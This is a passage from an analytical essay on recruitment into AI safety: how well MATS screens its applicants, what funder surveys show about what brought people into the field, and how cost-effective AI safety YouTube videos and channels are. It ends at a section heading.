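Mentors therefore had to consider only about a third of the applicants. This saves them time but risks losing strong applicants, because later reviewers can't reverse a rejection made at the early screening stage. Applicants can also use language models to write their answers. MATS found that text flagged as AI-written seemed to count against applicants even though there was no clear rule, and recommended making the policy explicit.

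Applying also takes up applicants' time. If each of the 2,077 people without an offer spent three hours on it, that adds up to more than 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. Some may also leave the field. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* reports conversations with a few people who gave up on AI safety after MATS or a similar programme rejected them. If a campaign attracts thousands of applicants for a hundred places, thousands will be rejected, and some of them might have been useful elsewhere.

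### Do heavy tails change the answer?

The formula gives average ability, but the value of research may rise much faster than ability. Suppose each additional standard deviation of ability multiplies a person's output by 3.6. Output then follows a log-normal distribution, and the top tenth of the pool produces half the total output, as in the European survey. The table gives the average output of the people chosen as a multiple of the wide pool's average.

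| Correlation of screen with ability | Narrow pool | Wide pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.7 | 5.0 | 6.2 |

The two pools still perform equally well at a correlation of about 0.5. Heavy tails therefore don't favour either strategy in themselves, although both sides cite them. They increase both the loss from choosing the wrong pool and the value of accurate screening. Raising the screen's correlation from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the output of people chosen from the wide pool 2.6 times. That may be a better use of money than finding another few thousand applicants.

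If research talent is heavy-tailed, the wide pool would be better if it contained a few extraordinary people missing from the narrow pool, but the narrow pool would be better if recruiters already knew who most of those people were.

### What do MATS's records show?

MATS has become much more selective. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications. In summer 2025 it accepted 4.3% of applicants, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. Someone speaking for MATS cited these figures in an online argument about whether fellows were getting worse. A commenter replied that the figures were evidence against a decline only under several further assumptions, and the MATS side agreed that the figures alone couldn't settle the question.

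When the acceptance rate falls from 33% to 4.3%, the selection intensity in the formula rises from about 1.1 to 2.1. If selection scores have a correlation of 0.5 with research ability, fellows would be half a standard deviation better, but only if the average applicant is as good as before. If the average applicant were half a standard deviation worse, the fellows would be no better, and a larger drop would make them worse.

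The two sides also disagreed about what counts as ability. The critic who started the argument thought that half of recent fellows couldn't explain why AI might threaten human existence, and that this made them worse contributors whatever their technical skill. The MATS side disputed this, and said that a growing number of mentors care mainly about how well fellows carry out research. A programme can therefore get better at selecting for one kind of ability while its fellows get worse at the other.

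The best evidence on how well MATS selects is an analysis dated 10 May 2026, covering five rounds of applications. It is unsigned and is not on MATS's own website. But its writer had access to MATS's applicant records, mentor ratings and alumni survey, and its figures of about 120 fellows and 100 mentors match those on MATS's public page *Summer 2026*. It is almost certainly internal work meant to help design the next round. Its technical notes mention a "project memory", which suggests an AI agent did much of the work.

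This internal analysis uses data that outsiders lack and includes several results that are unflattering to MATS, but it is careless in places. The text describes a shift in the applicant pool towards people with fewer qualifications, while the figures show the share with doctorates rising from 20% in the sixth round to 28% in the ninth. The share then drops to 8% in the tenth, but the categories for that round add up to only 75%, so the data may be incomplete. The figures are more trustworthy than the text, and results that recur in several rounds are more trustworthy than those from one.

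In three rounds of MATS admissions, applicants who got in tended to have higher scores on CodeSignal, a standard coding test. A randomly chosen applicant who got in had a 70 to 78% chance of having outscored a randomly chosen applicant who didn't, compared with 50% if scores didn't predict admission at all. But among the fellows, MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02 between test scores and mentors' later ratings. Pooling the three rounds gives about −0.09, with a margin of error of 0.14, so mentors did not rate higher-scoring fellows any better. The analysis recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight, but MATS has kept a coding test for its next round.

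Applications as a whole predicted somewhat more. MATS compared mentors' ratings with test scores, education and, in the later two rounds, reviewers' judgements of qualities such as an applicant's publications and independence. According to the text, these measures explained less than 25% of the variation in ratings, but the figures for the three rounds are 8%, 34% and 26%. With samples of only 55 to 67 fellows, six or more measures would appear to explain about a tenth of the variation by chance alone. The true share is therefore probably a quarter at most, equivalent to a correlation of 0.5 or less.

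Publication record was the most consistent predictor. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* found that reviewers' scores for past publications were related both to mentors' ratings and to whether fellows published afterwards. This fits the research on scientific careers and supports recruiting people who have already published. Publication record is less useful for finding talented students, who may have had no chance to publish.

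Personal impressions seem no more reliable. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* includes an exercise by an anonymous senior safety researcher, who listed 60 junior people from past meetings and compared how promising they had first seemed with how promising they seemed now. The average rating had barely changed, but individual ratings had typically moved by more than a point, and most ratings were between 5 and 8. The two people now at the top had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average", so someone recruiting from those meetings by first impression would probably have passed over both. The exercise is suggestive at best, because the researcher had to reconstruct the early ratings from memory.

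### Did larger pools raise the ratings?

MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports that mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed level from the sixth round to the ninth, while the share of fellows rated 8 or more out of 10 varied, at 22%, 33%, 25% and 40%. Larger applicant pools did not bring higher ratings. The seventh round had the fewest applicants, 878, and an average rating of 7.3, while the eighth had the most, 1,454, and an average of 7.2.

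That is weak evidence against larger pools, because the formula predicts almost no difference. The eighth round had more fellows as well as more applicants, so the fraction accepted fell only slightly, from about 8.7% to 7.3%, judging by the number of fellows with ratings. At a correlation of 0.5, that would raise average ability by only 0.04 standard deviations, which is too small to show up in mentors' ratings.

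MATS concluded that the applicant pool limits quality more than the selection method does. If so, outreach that brings in better applicants would help more than revising the tests again. But mentors' standards may have changed between rounds.

The ratings are an uncertain measure in other ways. Mentors score four separate qualities, but a single overall impression accounts for 60 to 70% of the variation in their scores. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports that mentors' ratings had correlations of only 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06, in successive rounds, with the grades given to fellows' research plans. Either the two measure different things or at least one is mostly noise. If the ratings are noisy, a screen will predict them poorly even if it predicts real ability.

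### Why a useful screen can look useless

MATS can observe how people perform only if it admits them, so it can't measure the full value of its screening. Yale's effective altruism group had the same problem with a student fellowship. It interviewed applicants, admitted about the top 15 per round, and later ranked those admitted by how involved they had become. In *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*, the group reported correlations between application scores and later involvement of −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07 over four rounds, and concluded that it should stop being so selective.

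A reader objected with an example from basketball. Among NBA players, height is only weakly related to pay or skill, but teams aren't wrong to choose tall players. Nearly everyone in the league is already tall, and the shorter players are there because they are exceptional in other ways. A test of whether height matters would have to include people who never made a team.

The example combines two effects. The first is range restriction, in which admitted people have such similar scores that the remaining differences are mostly noise. If a programme picks the top 2% on a screen with a correlation of 0.5, the correlation among those it admits will be only 0.19. With 60 fellows, an analyst could easily mistake that for zero. The effect is visible in MATS's data for summer 2026. In the whole applicant pool, applicants whom mentors ranked had outscored those they didn't rank 82% of the time. Among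 applicants who reached the mentors, the figure was 68%. The 82% figure is partly circular, since people below the cut could not be ranked.

The second effect comes from selecting on several qualities at once. An applicant who got into MATS with a poor coding score must have impressed reviewers in some other way, perhaps with research experience. Weak coders among the fellows will therefore tend to have other strengths, which can cancel or even reverse the advantage of good coding. So the coding test could be useful for choosing among 2,000 applicants and still show no relation to ratings among 70 fellows. The results are a reason to doubt the test, but the case for dropping it is weaker than the analysis suggests.

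These effects don't explain every screen's poor results. Yale's group pointed out that it had admitted most of the people it interviewed in its spring rounds, so the range of scores was not very restricted, and the correlations were still close to zero or negative. But each round had only about 15 fellows, so the margins of error were very wide. For spring 2020, the true correlation could have been anywhere from −0.67 to 0.66.

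MATS's records therefore don't show whether its screen is accurate enough to pass the break-even point in the example. Among fellows, application data correlate with ratings at perhaps 0.3 to 0.5. The correlation among all applicants is probably higher, and mentors also use interviews and work tests, which the calculation leaves out. But nobody knows how much weaker the applicants from broad outreach are, and that gap matters as much as the screen's accuracy. The safest inference is that MATS gains something by adding a wide pool to its existing one, if it still has enough time to assess people properly.

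A larger applicant pool may bring only a small gain for now. Ryan Kidd, MATS's chief executive, wrote when the program accepted about 15% of applicants that many of those rejected were already very proficient researchers or engineers. More applicants of that standard would add little while mentors are scarce. Applicant totals also overstate how many new people each round attracts. About 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*.

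A programme could properly test how well its screening works by admitting some people it would normally reject. Yale's group came close to this in its next autumn round, when it admitted everyone it interviewed. MATS can't take 2,000 fellows, but it could fill a few places by lottery from the applicants who reached the mentors. The mentors would have to agree, because they are volunteers and choose their own fellows. Following the careers of rejected applicants would be cheaper, but the results would be harder to interpret, because the people MATS accepted have had its training and contacts as well as better scores.

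## What do people in the field say brought them in?

MATS's admissions records begin when someone applies, so they don't show what made that person want to work on AI safety. Most evidence on that comes from asking people, and the most detailed answers come from two surveys that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) ran in 2020 and 2023, partly to find out what its own grants had achieved.

### The 2020 survey

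The 2020 survey was by invitation only. Open Philanthropy asked well-connected advisers to recommend people whose careers looked especially valuable for humanity's long-term future. As a rough standard, an adviser should have been willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep the person in the field. Open Philanthropy offered each person $200 to fill in a form that probably took about three hours. Of the 242 people invited, 217 replied. But some advisers worked at organisations that the form asked about, and people unknown to the advisers had little chance of an invitation.

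Some of the respondents worked in biosecurity or on expanding effective altruism rather than in AI safety, and a large group had not settled on a field. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) reports that 39% had a doctorate or were studying for one, and that 61% had attended one of the world's top 15 universities. The respondents were also much more involved in effective altruism than the people who answered an open survey of the movement that year.

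On the form, people were first asked to list anything since their early teens that had raised their expected positive impact above that of peers with similar abilities and backgrounds, and were told to look beyond effective altruism. They then chose the four most important items. Open Philanthropy sorted the resulting 867 answers by hand. About 62% of the answers, such as medical school, a supportive family or an open mind, did not name a particular person, organisation, publication or group that Open Philanthropy could count.

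The other 38% are more useful for comparing recruitment strategies. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose gives about 40% of the credit within that group to organisations, 30% to specific people, 15% to books, blogs and other publications, and 10% to local groups and online forums. The 15% probably understates the influence of published work, because an answer such as "Finding 80K online" was credited to 80,000 Hours as an organisation, even though the person had found a website.

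Respondents later rated how much each of 34 listed organisations, publications and groups had helped. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second when people were prompted with its name, but 13th or 15th when they weren't. Local groups, including student groups, fell from first or joint first without prompting to fourth or seventh with it. Open Philanthropy also looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about a fifth had contradicted themselves by ranking different influences highest in the open question and on the list. The unprompted answers are probably better evidence, since respondents knew that a funder was asking and that it could see their names.

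### The 2023 survey

In 2023 Open Philanthropy put similar questions to 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed fairly likely to. They included staff at AI companies and at technical, policy and field-building organisations, along with promising people early in their careers. The table gives some of the influences that people named unprompted among their top four, as listed in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*.

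| Influence | Respondents | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |
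| Redwood Research's bootcamps | 7 | 2% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals online course | 5 | 2% |

MacAskill and Ord are philosophers who helped found effective altruism, and Alexander writes a blog popular with LessWrong's readers. Most of the influences in the survey date from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new, so the low figures for MATS and the online course don't show that training programmes had little effect.

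Overall, 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the funder's own team was supporting. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites the survey, giving the figure as "over 60%", to argue that AI safety would have grown much less without deliberate field-building. 80,000 Hours has an interest in this argument, since it was second on the list and receives money from the same funder.

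The 60% figure only weakly supports that argument. Open Philanthropy found its respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through field-building organisations. A search that starts with student groups and fellowships will find people they influenced. In an extreme case of this effect, 61% of respondents to 80,000 Hours' 2022 survey of its own users said that 80,000 Hours had influenced their careers more than any other resource connected with effective altruism. Only 20% of Open Philanthropy's respondents put 80,000 Hours among their top four influences of any kind.

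The answers also don't show how many of these people would have entered the field anyway, and the figures on fellows' later jobs have the same problem.

### Open content or personal contact?

Sorting the 2023 answers by channel gives a rough test of the two strategies. Open content received 129 mentions, with 106 for seven authors and blogs and 23 for the forums LessWrong and the EA Forum. University groups, conferences, and a handful of camps, workshops and fellowships, which can count as personal contact, received 153. Another 78 mentions fit neither heading well because they were for funders, research organisations, an online course taught in groups, or a category labelled only "broad group".

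The remaining 66 mentions are of 80,000 Hours, which has a website and podcast open to anyone but also gives individual advice to people who apply. Whether broad outreach or targeted recruitment has more mentions depends on how these 66 are classified.

| Treatment of 80,000 Hours | Open content | Personal contact | Content's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 129 | 153 | 46% |
| All open content | 195 | 153 | 56% |
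| Split equally | 162 | 186 | 47% |
| All personal contact | 129 | 219 | 37% |

These are counts of mentions, so someone who named both Yudkowsky and Bostrom appears twice. Under any of these assumptions, both open content and personal contact influenced a large share of the people who ended up in the field.

Personal contact is also a much wider category than targeted recruitment. Anyone at a university can usually attend a student group's meeting, although choosing which universities have groups is a kind of targeting. Many introductions come from friends who are not recruiting for anyone. In Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, no single person had introduced more than two respondents to effective altruism and related ideas. The importance of friends and student groups is therefore poor evidence that cold emails like Arkose's work, since those come from strangers.

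Success may also be more concentrated in broad outreach than in targeted recruitment. Before the 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy thought a few projects might prove more than 100 times as influential as the others. In the results, the most influential of the 34 items on its list scored only about 40 times as many points as the least. But Open Philanthropy had chosen the list from projects it already knew, so it left out blogs and videos that hardly anyone noticed. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* warns that most people who produce content should expect little reach, whereas a programme or event can have a sizeable effect without being exceptionally good. If that is right, the 37 mentions of Yudkowsky's writing are a poor guide to what another writer will achieve.

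### From a book to a job

Content seems to matter most at the beginning. In the 2020 survey, only 36% of respondents' first encounters with the ideas involved someone they knew personally. The other 64% included some people who first met the ideas in a philosophy class or at a group's event, because Open Philanthropy counted only one-to-one relationships. Still, books, blogs and websites were common starting points. Four people found 80,000 Hours by searching the web for careers that do good. When the same respondents chose their most important influences, they gave specific people about twice as much credit as publications.

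The career stories in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* fit this sequence. The grantmaker who wrote it asked nine people how they got to their current jobs and what mattered most. Six started with a book or a website, and all nine credited a friend, a group, a workshop or a mentor with a later step.

Neel Nanda, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* at 14 and discovered LessWrong and effective altruism through it. Nanda later took part in a summer camp and the effective altruism group at Cambridge, but still expected to work in finance and found AI safety "kind of weird and vague". After a call in Nanda's second year of university, 80,000 Hours made introductions to people working in AI safety. Nanda already knew some of them but had never asked them about their work. After graduating, Nanda nearly accepted a job at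 the trading firm Jane Street, but chose a year of AI safety internships instead and then took a job at Anthropic.

Someone gave Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a copy of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He studied machine learning to prepare for safety work, but began doing research on the side only in 2022, when a grant eased his worries about money and a stable career. He paused his doctorate to join MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo, which he says "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS".

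Ryan Kidd of MATS ranked four influences. The first was the effective altruism group at his university in Queensland, and the second was *The Precipice*, Ord's book about threats to humanity's survival. The third was a 2022 workshop that brought him from Australia to Berkeley, where he met funders and researchers. The fourth was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which he had read at school.

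The grantmaker chose people whose work seemed valuable and acknowledges some cherry-picking, so the stories can't show how common this path is, but they do suggest how personal contact helps. Nanda and Hobbhahn both knew the arguments for years before working on the problem. They lacked a clear picture of the job, the money to try it, or someone who thought they could do it. The grantmaker speculates that people who have followed the subject online in a detached way start to treat a career change as a real possibility when they meet others at a similar stage.

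If most recruits need both content and personal contact, neither can take sole credit for producing them. Suppose 10,000 people read a book, 2% of them become seriously interested, and 10% of those meet someone who helps them find a place. All 20 of the resulting recruits might name both the book and the helper in a survey. Doubling either the number of readers or the share of interested people who find help would give 40 recruits, so the better investment is whichever costs less to double. The surveys don't show which one that is, because Open Philanthropy did not adjust its results for what each influence had cost.

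The two strategies still compete for money. If programmes such as SPAR already turn away most of their applicants, reaching more readers will add fewer researchers than the example implies.

The two kinds of outreach also overlap. Hobbhahn got his copy of *Superintelligence* from another person, and Gabriel Wu, who now works on alignment at OpenAI, was a first-year student at Harvard when someone gave him *The Precipice*. Aric Floyd presents the 80,000 Hours films, which are some of the field's most widely seen publicity. He credits people in the movement who sought him out individually, including the organisers of a workshop that spent what he called a "kind of absurd" amount on each guest.

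Open content can reach people before a recruiter has any reason to look for them. Half of the 2020 respondents who gave an age had first encountered the ideas by age 20. Open Philanthropy also asked them what age would have been best. The median answer was about 16, and respondents often explained that they would have chosen a different university subject. People who now hold these views may overestimate how receptive they were as teenagers. Respondents also disagreed about how to attract others like themselves, and no single kind of outreach stood out in their advice.

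### How applicants heard of MATS

Programmes can ask people what influenced them while their memories are fresh. On its interest form for the summer 2023 round, MATS asked "How did you hear about us?", and 381 people answered. MATS concluded from the answers that its fellows generally came from the AI safety and effective altruism communities. It advertised mainly by word of mouth, in AI safety Slack groups, on specialist job boards, and on LessWrong and the EA Forum.

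That result partly reflects where MATS had placed its advertisements. The people who filled in the form were also not the same group as those it later admitted. The question was about MATS, not AI safety, so someone who had watched videos about AI safety for years and then noticed MATS on a job board would probably have answered "job board".

The same distinction helps to interpret the small early response to MATS's advertising on Rob Miles's channels that year. One possible reason is that MATS expected applicants to know as much as someone who had finished an introductory course. Viewers who first heard of AI safety from Miles that month would not have been ready to apply, and long-standing viewers might already have known about MATS. MATS also advertised more to AI safety student groups for the same round, so the response does not isolate the effect of either channel.

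An informal poll in 2025 gives a very different impression of Miles. Someone comparing the cost-effectiveness of AI safety video channels asked roughly 50 people over three days which creators they watched or liked best. All of them named Miles first, which surprised the pollster because other channels had far more views. Three people also said they worked in AI safety because of his videos.

The poll is better evidence of who is well known within a small circle than of what recruits people. About 46 of the 50 respondents were at a shared workspace or a regular social event in San Francisco, and the other four were acquaintances who worked in AI safety. The maker of a competing channel objected that Miles was bound to come to mind first because, for about eight years, he had been almost the only person making videos of himself explaining AI safety. Miles does not appear among the influences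 published from the funder's 2023 survey, although that list includes items with as few as five mentions. The fact that three people credited him is still some evidence that videos can start a career, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

### Who is missing from the answers

Both funder surveys cover people whose recruitment succeeded. Rose points out that the 2020 survey captured very little about people who started towards this kind of work and turned away, or who never started but might have. Its respondents could report whether anything had hindered them, and for nearly all the influences listed, harm made up less than a tenth of the points. Organisations and writings connected with LessWrong and its circle tended to attract more negative reactions than the others, even when their overall influence was strongly positive. But anyone they had put off completely would not have received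 the survey. The surveys therefore can't show how many potential recruits are lost to a bad first impression, which is the number that matters most to critics of mass media.

Respondents may overstate the role of personal contact. Arepo's doubt about whether people can report what first interested them applies here too, since a conversation that led to a job is easier to recall than an article read years earlier. Respondents may also give too much weight to recent events, which would again lead them to credit a mentor over something they read.

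The surveys also take years to reflect new media. The 2020 respondents had typically first met the ideas in 2015, and people took two to four years to come to the advisers' attention. Only about 2% of respondents said a podcast had introduced them. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, which anyone in effective altruism could answer, found that podcasts had introduced 15.2% of those who joined that year. Most of the people introduced by podcasts named the one hosted by the writer Sam Harris. Not all of them went on to work in the field, but one popular podcast had clearly changed how people arrived, and the survey of invited respondents had largely missed the change.

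With a similar delay, people who first heard of AI safety from the 2025 film about *AI 2027* would begin to appear in such a survey in about 2027. The 2023 results are therefore almost no guide to how the recent films have affected recruitment. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* says that many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, whereas newcomers now more often discover the subject directly. Conferences and authors associated with effective altruism may have lost some of their influence since 2023.

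Knowing people in the field still seems to help. When MATS analysed applications in May 2026, it found that references from people at AI safety organisations were more strongly linked to selection than any other kind of reference. These referees may recognise good candidates, or mentors may trust people they know. Either way, many successful careers will involve personal contact partly because selectors reward it, even if it did nothing to interest the person in the field.

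Older recruits may describe a different path from the students in most published stories. *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* draws on interviews with experienced professionals from fields such as law, operations and communications. Thirteen people with an average of 15 years' experience called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. University groups could have done little for them. Many had already spent years hiring or managing people, so inexperience with job markets is unlikely to explain their difficulty.

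## What have videos and books for the public achieved?

People who discovered AI safety through a film in 2025 are mostly too new to appear in surveys of the field, so the evidence on recent films and books comes largely from the people who made them. They have good records of cost and attention but know much less about what their audiences did next.

### What is an hour of viewing worth?

The 80,000 Hours video team gives figures for the first two long films on its YouTube channel in *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context* (December 2025). The first film is about *AI 2027*, and the second is about an episode in which Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler".

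| | *AI 2027* | MechaHitler |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, including staff time | $160,000 | $174,000 |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share of the film watched | 29% | 35% |
| New subscribers | 197,000 | 50,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |
| Adjusted cost if an hour is worth 1/3 of an hour's reading | $0.33 | $1.17 |
| Adjusted cost if it is worth 1/300 | $33 | $117 |

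The last two rows use the team's guess about how an hour of viewing compares with an hour of reading the 80,000 Hours website. The team values viewing less because fewer viewers are the kind of people 80,000 Hours wants to reach and because watching is more passive than reading, but values it more because few viewers would have found 80,000 Hours any other way.

People spent about 157,000 hours reading the website in 2024. The first film was worth somewhere between 11 days and three years of reading at that rate, a hundredfold range that is too wide to support much of a conclusion.

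The team argues that even at 1/300, the first film would be at the cheaper end of the programmes 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile. The organisation's accounts make this less obvious. In a review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) reports spending $10.38 million in 2024 and recording about 579,000 hours of engagement with its content, or $18 an hour. That figure overstates the cost of the content, because the spending also covered career advice and a job board. Still, by this crude standard the film was good value only if an hour of viewing was worth more than about 1/160 of an ordinary hour of engagement. The team's range for that value runs from well below 1/160 to well above it.

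The 11-cent figure also depends on an exceptional success. The team had expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views. If the film had drawn 50,000 views of the same average length, each hour of viewing would have cost about $20 before any adjustment. The subject may explain part of the success, since a BBC film about *AI 2027* also did unusually well and another YouTuber's video on it got eight times her usual audience. The team's second film shows that the first was not a complete fluke, although it started with the subscribers the first had won. By spring 2026 the first film had passed 10 million views and the second 3 million, according to 80,000 Hours' *Open position* (2026), a job advertisement that also mentions a Webby award for documentary storytelling.

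None of these figures measures whether anyone changed career. The views, watch hours and subscriber counts could be the same whether a film produced many researchers or almost none. If one view in 100,000 led to a researcher who would not otherwise have joined the field, the first film would have produced 89 researchers at about $1,800 each, before the cost of training them. That would make it an exceptionally good investment in field-building. If the rate were one in ten million, the film would have produced one researcher or none.

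The team acknowledges this gap in its data and wasn't sure what it wanted viewers to do. When a reader who evaluates animal charities asked what the films were meant to achieve, Chana Messinger, who runs the programme, replied that the team had no final measure of success yet and hoped to have more clarity within a quarter or two. The video section of 80,000 Hours' March *Half-year update* (2026) reports views, new staff and a recommendation from the YouTuber Hank Green, but no such measure.

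Where a film sends its viewers also matters. A critic who followed the links from the first 80,000 Hours film soon after its release reached a job list where three of the top five jobs were at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An article on whether to work at such companies was much harder to find. The critic guessed that 1% of viewers, or tens of thousands of people, might consider a new career, but the complaint doesn't depend on that figure. For its third film, the team built a new page with separate directions for people who need more background, more skills or a list of openings, and said it could have made the next steps clearer before.

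Older data on video are also inconclusive. *How to improve EA's presence on YouTube* cites a 2024 survey of effective altruists in which podcasts, TED talks and videos combined accounted for less than 12% of first encounters with the movement. The article treats this as a sign of untapped potential, but it could equally mean that video is a poor way to recruit people. The survey also took place before 80,000 Hours had released either film.

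### A common scale for video channels

The most ambitious attempt to compare channels comes from Marcus Abramovitch, a grantmaker, and Austin Chen of Manifund, a platform that funds AI safety projects. Abramovitch and Chen, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), wanted a public measure that donors could use in the way they use estimates of lives saved per dollar in global health. They proposed the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

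Adjusted minutes per dollar = (views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment) ÷ cost

The first three factors give the total minutes people spent watching. Abramovitch used creators' own records where they supplied them. Otherwise, he took view counts and video lengths from YouTube and assumed that the average viewer watched a third of each video.

The other three factors are judgements. Audience measures how much it matters who is watching, with a random person in the world scoring 1. Abramovitch considered basing this score on income, which would give the average American about 7, but he would rather reach a poor computer science student at MIT than a mid-level property developer in Miami. He gave Rob Miles's audience 12, two interview podcasts 6, and Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers, 4.

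Fidelity covers how well a video conveys its message and how important that message is. The average Rob Miles video scores 1. Another video scores 0.25 if someone would trade four minutes of it for one minute of a Rob Miles video. No other channel scored above 0.5. Alignment measures how closely the message matches what the scorer wants viewers to hear, on a scale from −1 to 1. A donor who mainly wants people to change careers might give 1 to a video urging that and 0.5 to one calling for a pause in AI development.

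Cost includes a market wage for unpaid work, and any income from advertising or sponsors is subtracted. Subtracting income triples the score of *The Cognitive Revolution*, an interview podcast, because Abramovitch put its costs at $750,000 and its income at $500,000. He put the cost of the *AI 2027* film at $126,000, including about $75,000 for staff time, which the video team later put at about $110,000.

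*The Cognitive Revolution* and Drew Spartz's channel AI Species ranked highest, and well-made videos of between 5 and 30 minutes also did well. Rational Animations had the most views but ranked eighth, mainly because it spent $4.4 million, more than all the other channels combined. The debate show Doom Debates ranked third from last, and short clips on TikTok also scored badly.

Good channels produced 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen compared this with paying people the average global income to watch, which would buy 10 minutes per dollar, and with YouTube advertising, which would buy about 8. A Super Bowl advertisement would buy about 24 after adjusting for its mostly American audience. These comparisons somewhat favor the channels. The figures for paid viewing and YouTube advertising have no audience adjustment, whereas every channel received an audience score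 of at least 2 because people with internet access and free time are better placed than the average person in the world. Chen conceded that this baseline might inflate the scores and was more confident in the ranking than in what an adjusted minute is worth.

But the ranking also depends heavily on the weights. The table below gives worked examples for two channels. The first row uses the published estimate for Miles, and the second uses corrected viewing figures for TikTok clips by Michaël Trazzi, who also makes podcasts and documentaries about AI.

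| | Unadjusted minutes per dollar | Score with Abramovitch's weights | Score with other weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rob Miles | 32 | 379 (combined weight 12) | 126 (audience cut to 4) |
| Trazzi's TikTok clips | 160 | 16 (combined weight 0.1) | 160 (Trazzi's own weight, 1) |

With Abramovitch's weights, Miles's videos are 24 times as cost-effective as Trazzi's clips, which are less cost-effective than a Super Bowl ad. The clips become more cost-effective than Miles's videos if Miles's audience gets the same score as Rational Animations' audience and the clips get the weight Trazzi thinks they deserve.

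Trazzi had an obvious interest in a higher weight, but he pointed out that most of the viewing time came from clips several minutes long and that 61% of the audience was over 35. When another reader questioned his fidelity score of 0.9, he halved it. Trazzi also argued that Abramovitch had overrated Miles's audience by relying on the informal poll in which everyone named Miles first. Abramovitch answered that many of Miles's viewers came from Computerphile, a computer science channel popular with technically minded young people. He thought the score for Miles's audience might even be too low.

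The basic data were uncertain too. Miles pointed out that the estimate put his costs at $1 million, when his grants came to about $300,000. It also left out his appearances on Computerphile, which had more viewing time than his own channel. He calculated that together these errors understated his cost-effectiveness at least twelvefold. Chen explained that the $1 million was meant to include the salary Miles could have earned elsewhere, so part of the gap is a disagreement about what counts as a cost. Abramovitch and Chen published quickly, invited corrections, and encouraged readers to copy the spreadsheet and enter their own weights. The exercise is therefore more useful for finding out where people disagree than for choosing which channel to fund.

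It also covers only channels that survived. A funder deciding whether to back new creators would need to include the cost of those who gave up or never found an audience. The host of Doom Debates raised the opposite concern, that scoring a young channel on its first year leaves out how much it might grow.

### Minutes or actions?

Several readers objected to counting minutes at all. One compared it to counting the mosquito nets a charity hands out instead of the cases of malaria it prevents. Another thought the first few minutes do most of the good, and so would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one, even though the second involves more viewing time.

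Abramovitch agreed that each extra minute is probably worth a little less than the last, but thought the decline was slow. He asked when anyone had acted because of a video under a minute long. Spartz offered some evidence from advertising, where a view of a short video earns its creator 10 to 100 times less than a view of a long one. Advertisers evidently believe that people who watch longer videos are easier to influence. But buying a sponsor's product is a much smaller decision than changing career, so the ratio may not apply.

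In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), Trazzi proposed measuring a video's impact by multiplying its views by the share of viewers who do what it asks. His main example is a video by a small channel, Siliconversations, which urged viewers to email their political representatives about AI. The campaign group ControlAI had built a tool that let them do this in 17 seconds. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. ControlAI also worked with Rational Animations on a video that had 1.4 million views, but Trazzi believes, from talking to both organisations, that it led to far fewer emails.

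If so, the smaller video got at least 17 times as many emails per view. Trazzi attributes this to the whole video being about sending an email. The Rational Animations video would have ranked higher by viewing time, unless people switched it off almost at once. The comparison is a strong argument against using minutes watched to measure political action. It is much weaker evidence about recruitment, because sending an email takes seconds and needs no ability in machine learning. Someone could have watched the Rational Animations video at age 17, sent no email, and started a doctorate in AI safety five years later.

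Trazzi recognises this and calls his own formula potentially short-sighted, because a video may be the first step in a career change that takes years. He would compare videos only with others with the same purpose, such as introducing the subject, prompting action or informing people who already work in the field. He would also give extra credit for filling a gap and for originality. His example of originality is *Writing Doom*, a short film by Suzy Shepherd that cost less than $20,000 by his estimate and had about 500,000 views. He argues that someone who has seen five videos about *AI 2027* will learn more from a new story than from a sixth. These additions make sense in principle, but each requires guessing another number.

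Better measurement would not be very difficult. Trazzi suggested that 80,000 Hours and ControlAI publish their traffic from particular videos. A proposal on Manifund is to hold eight viewing sessions in Berkeley, observe what people understand and want to know next, and compare the results with YouTube's statistics. For recruitment, the most useful step would be for courses and fellowships to ask every applicant how they first heard of AI safety, then track how far those who name a video get.

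### A bestseller and a documentary

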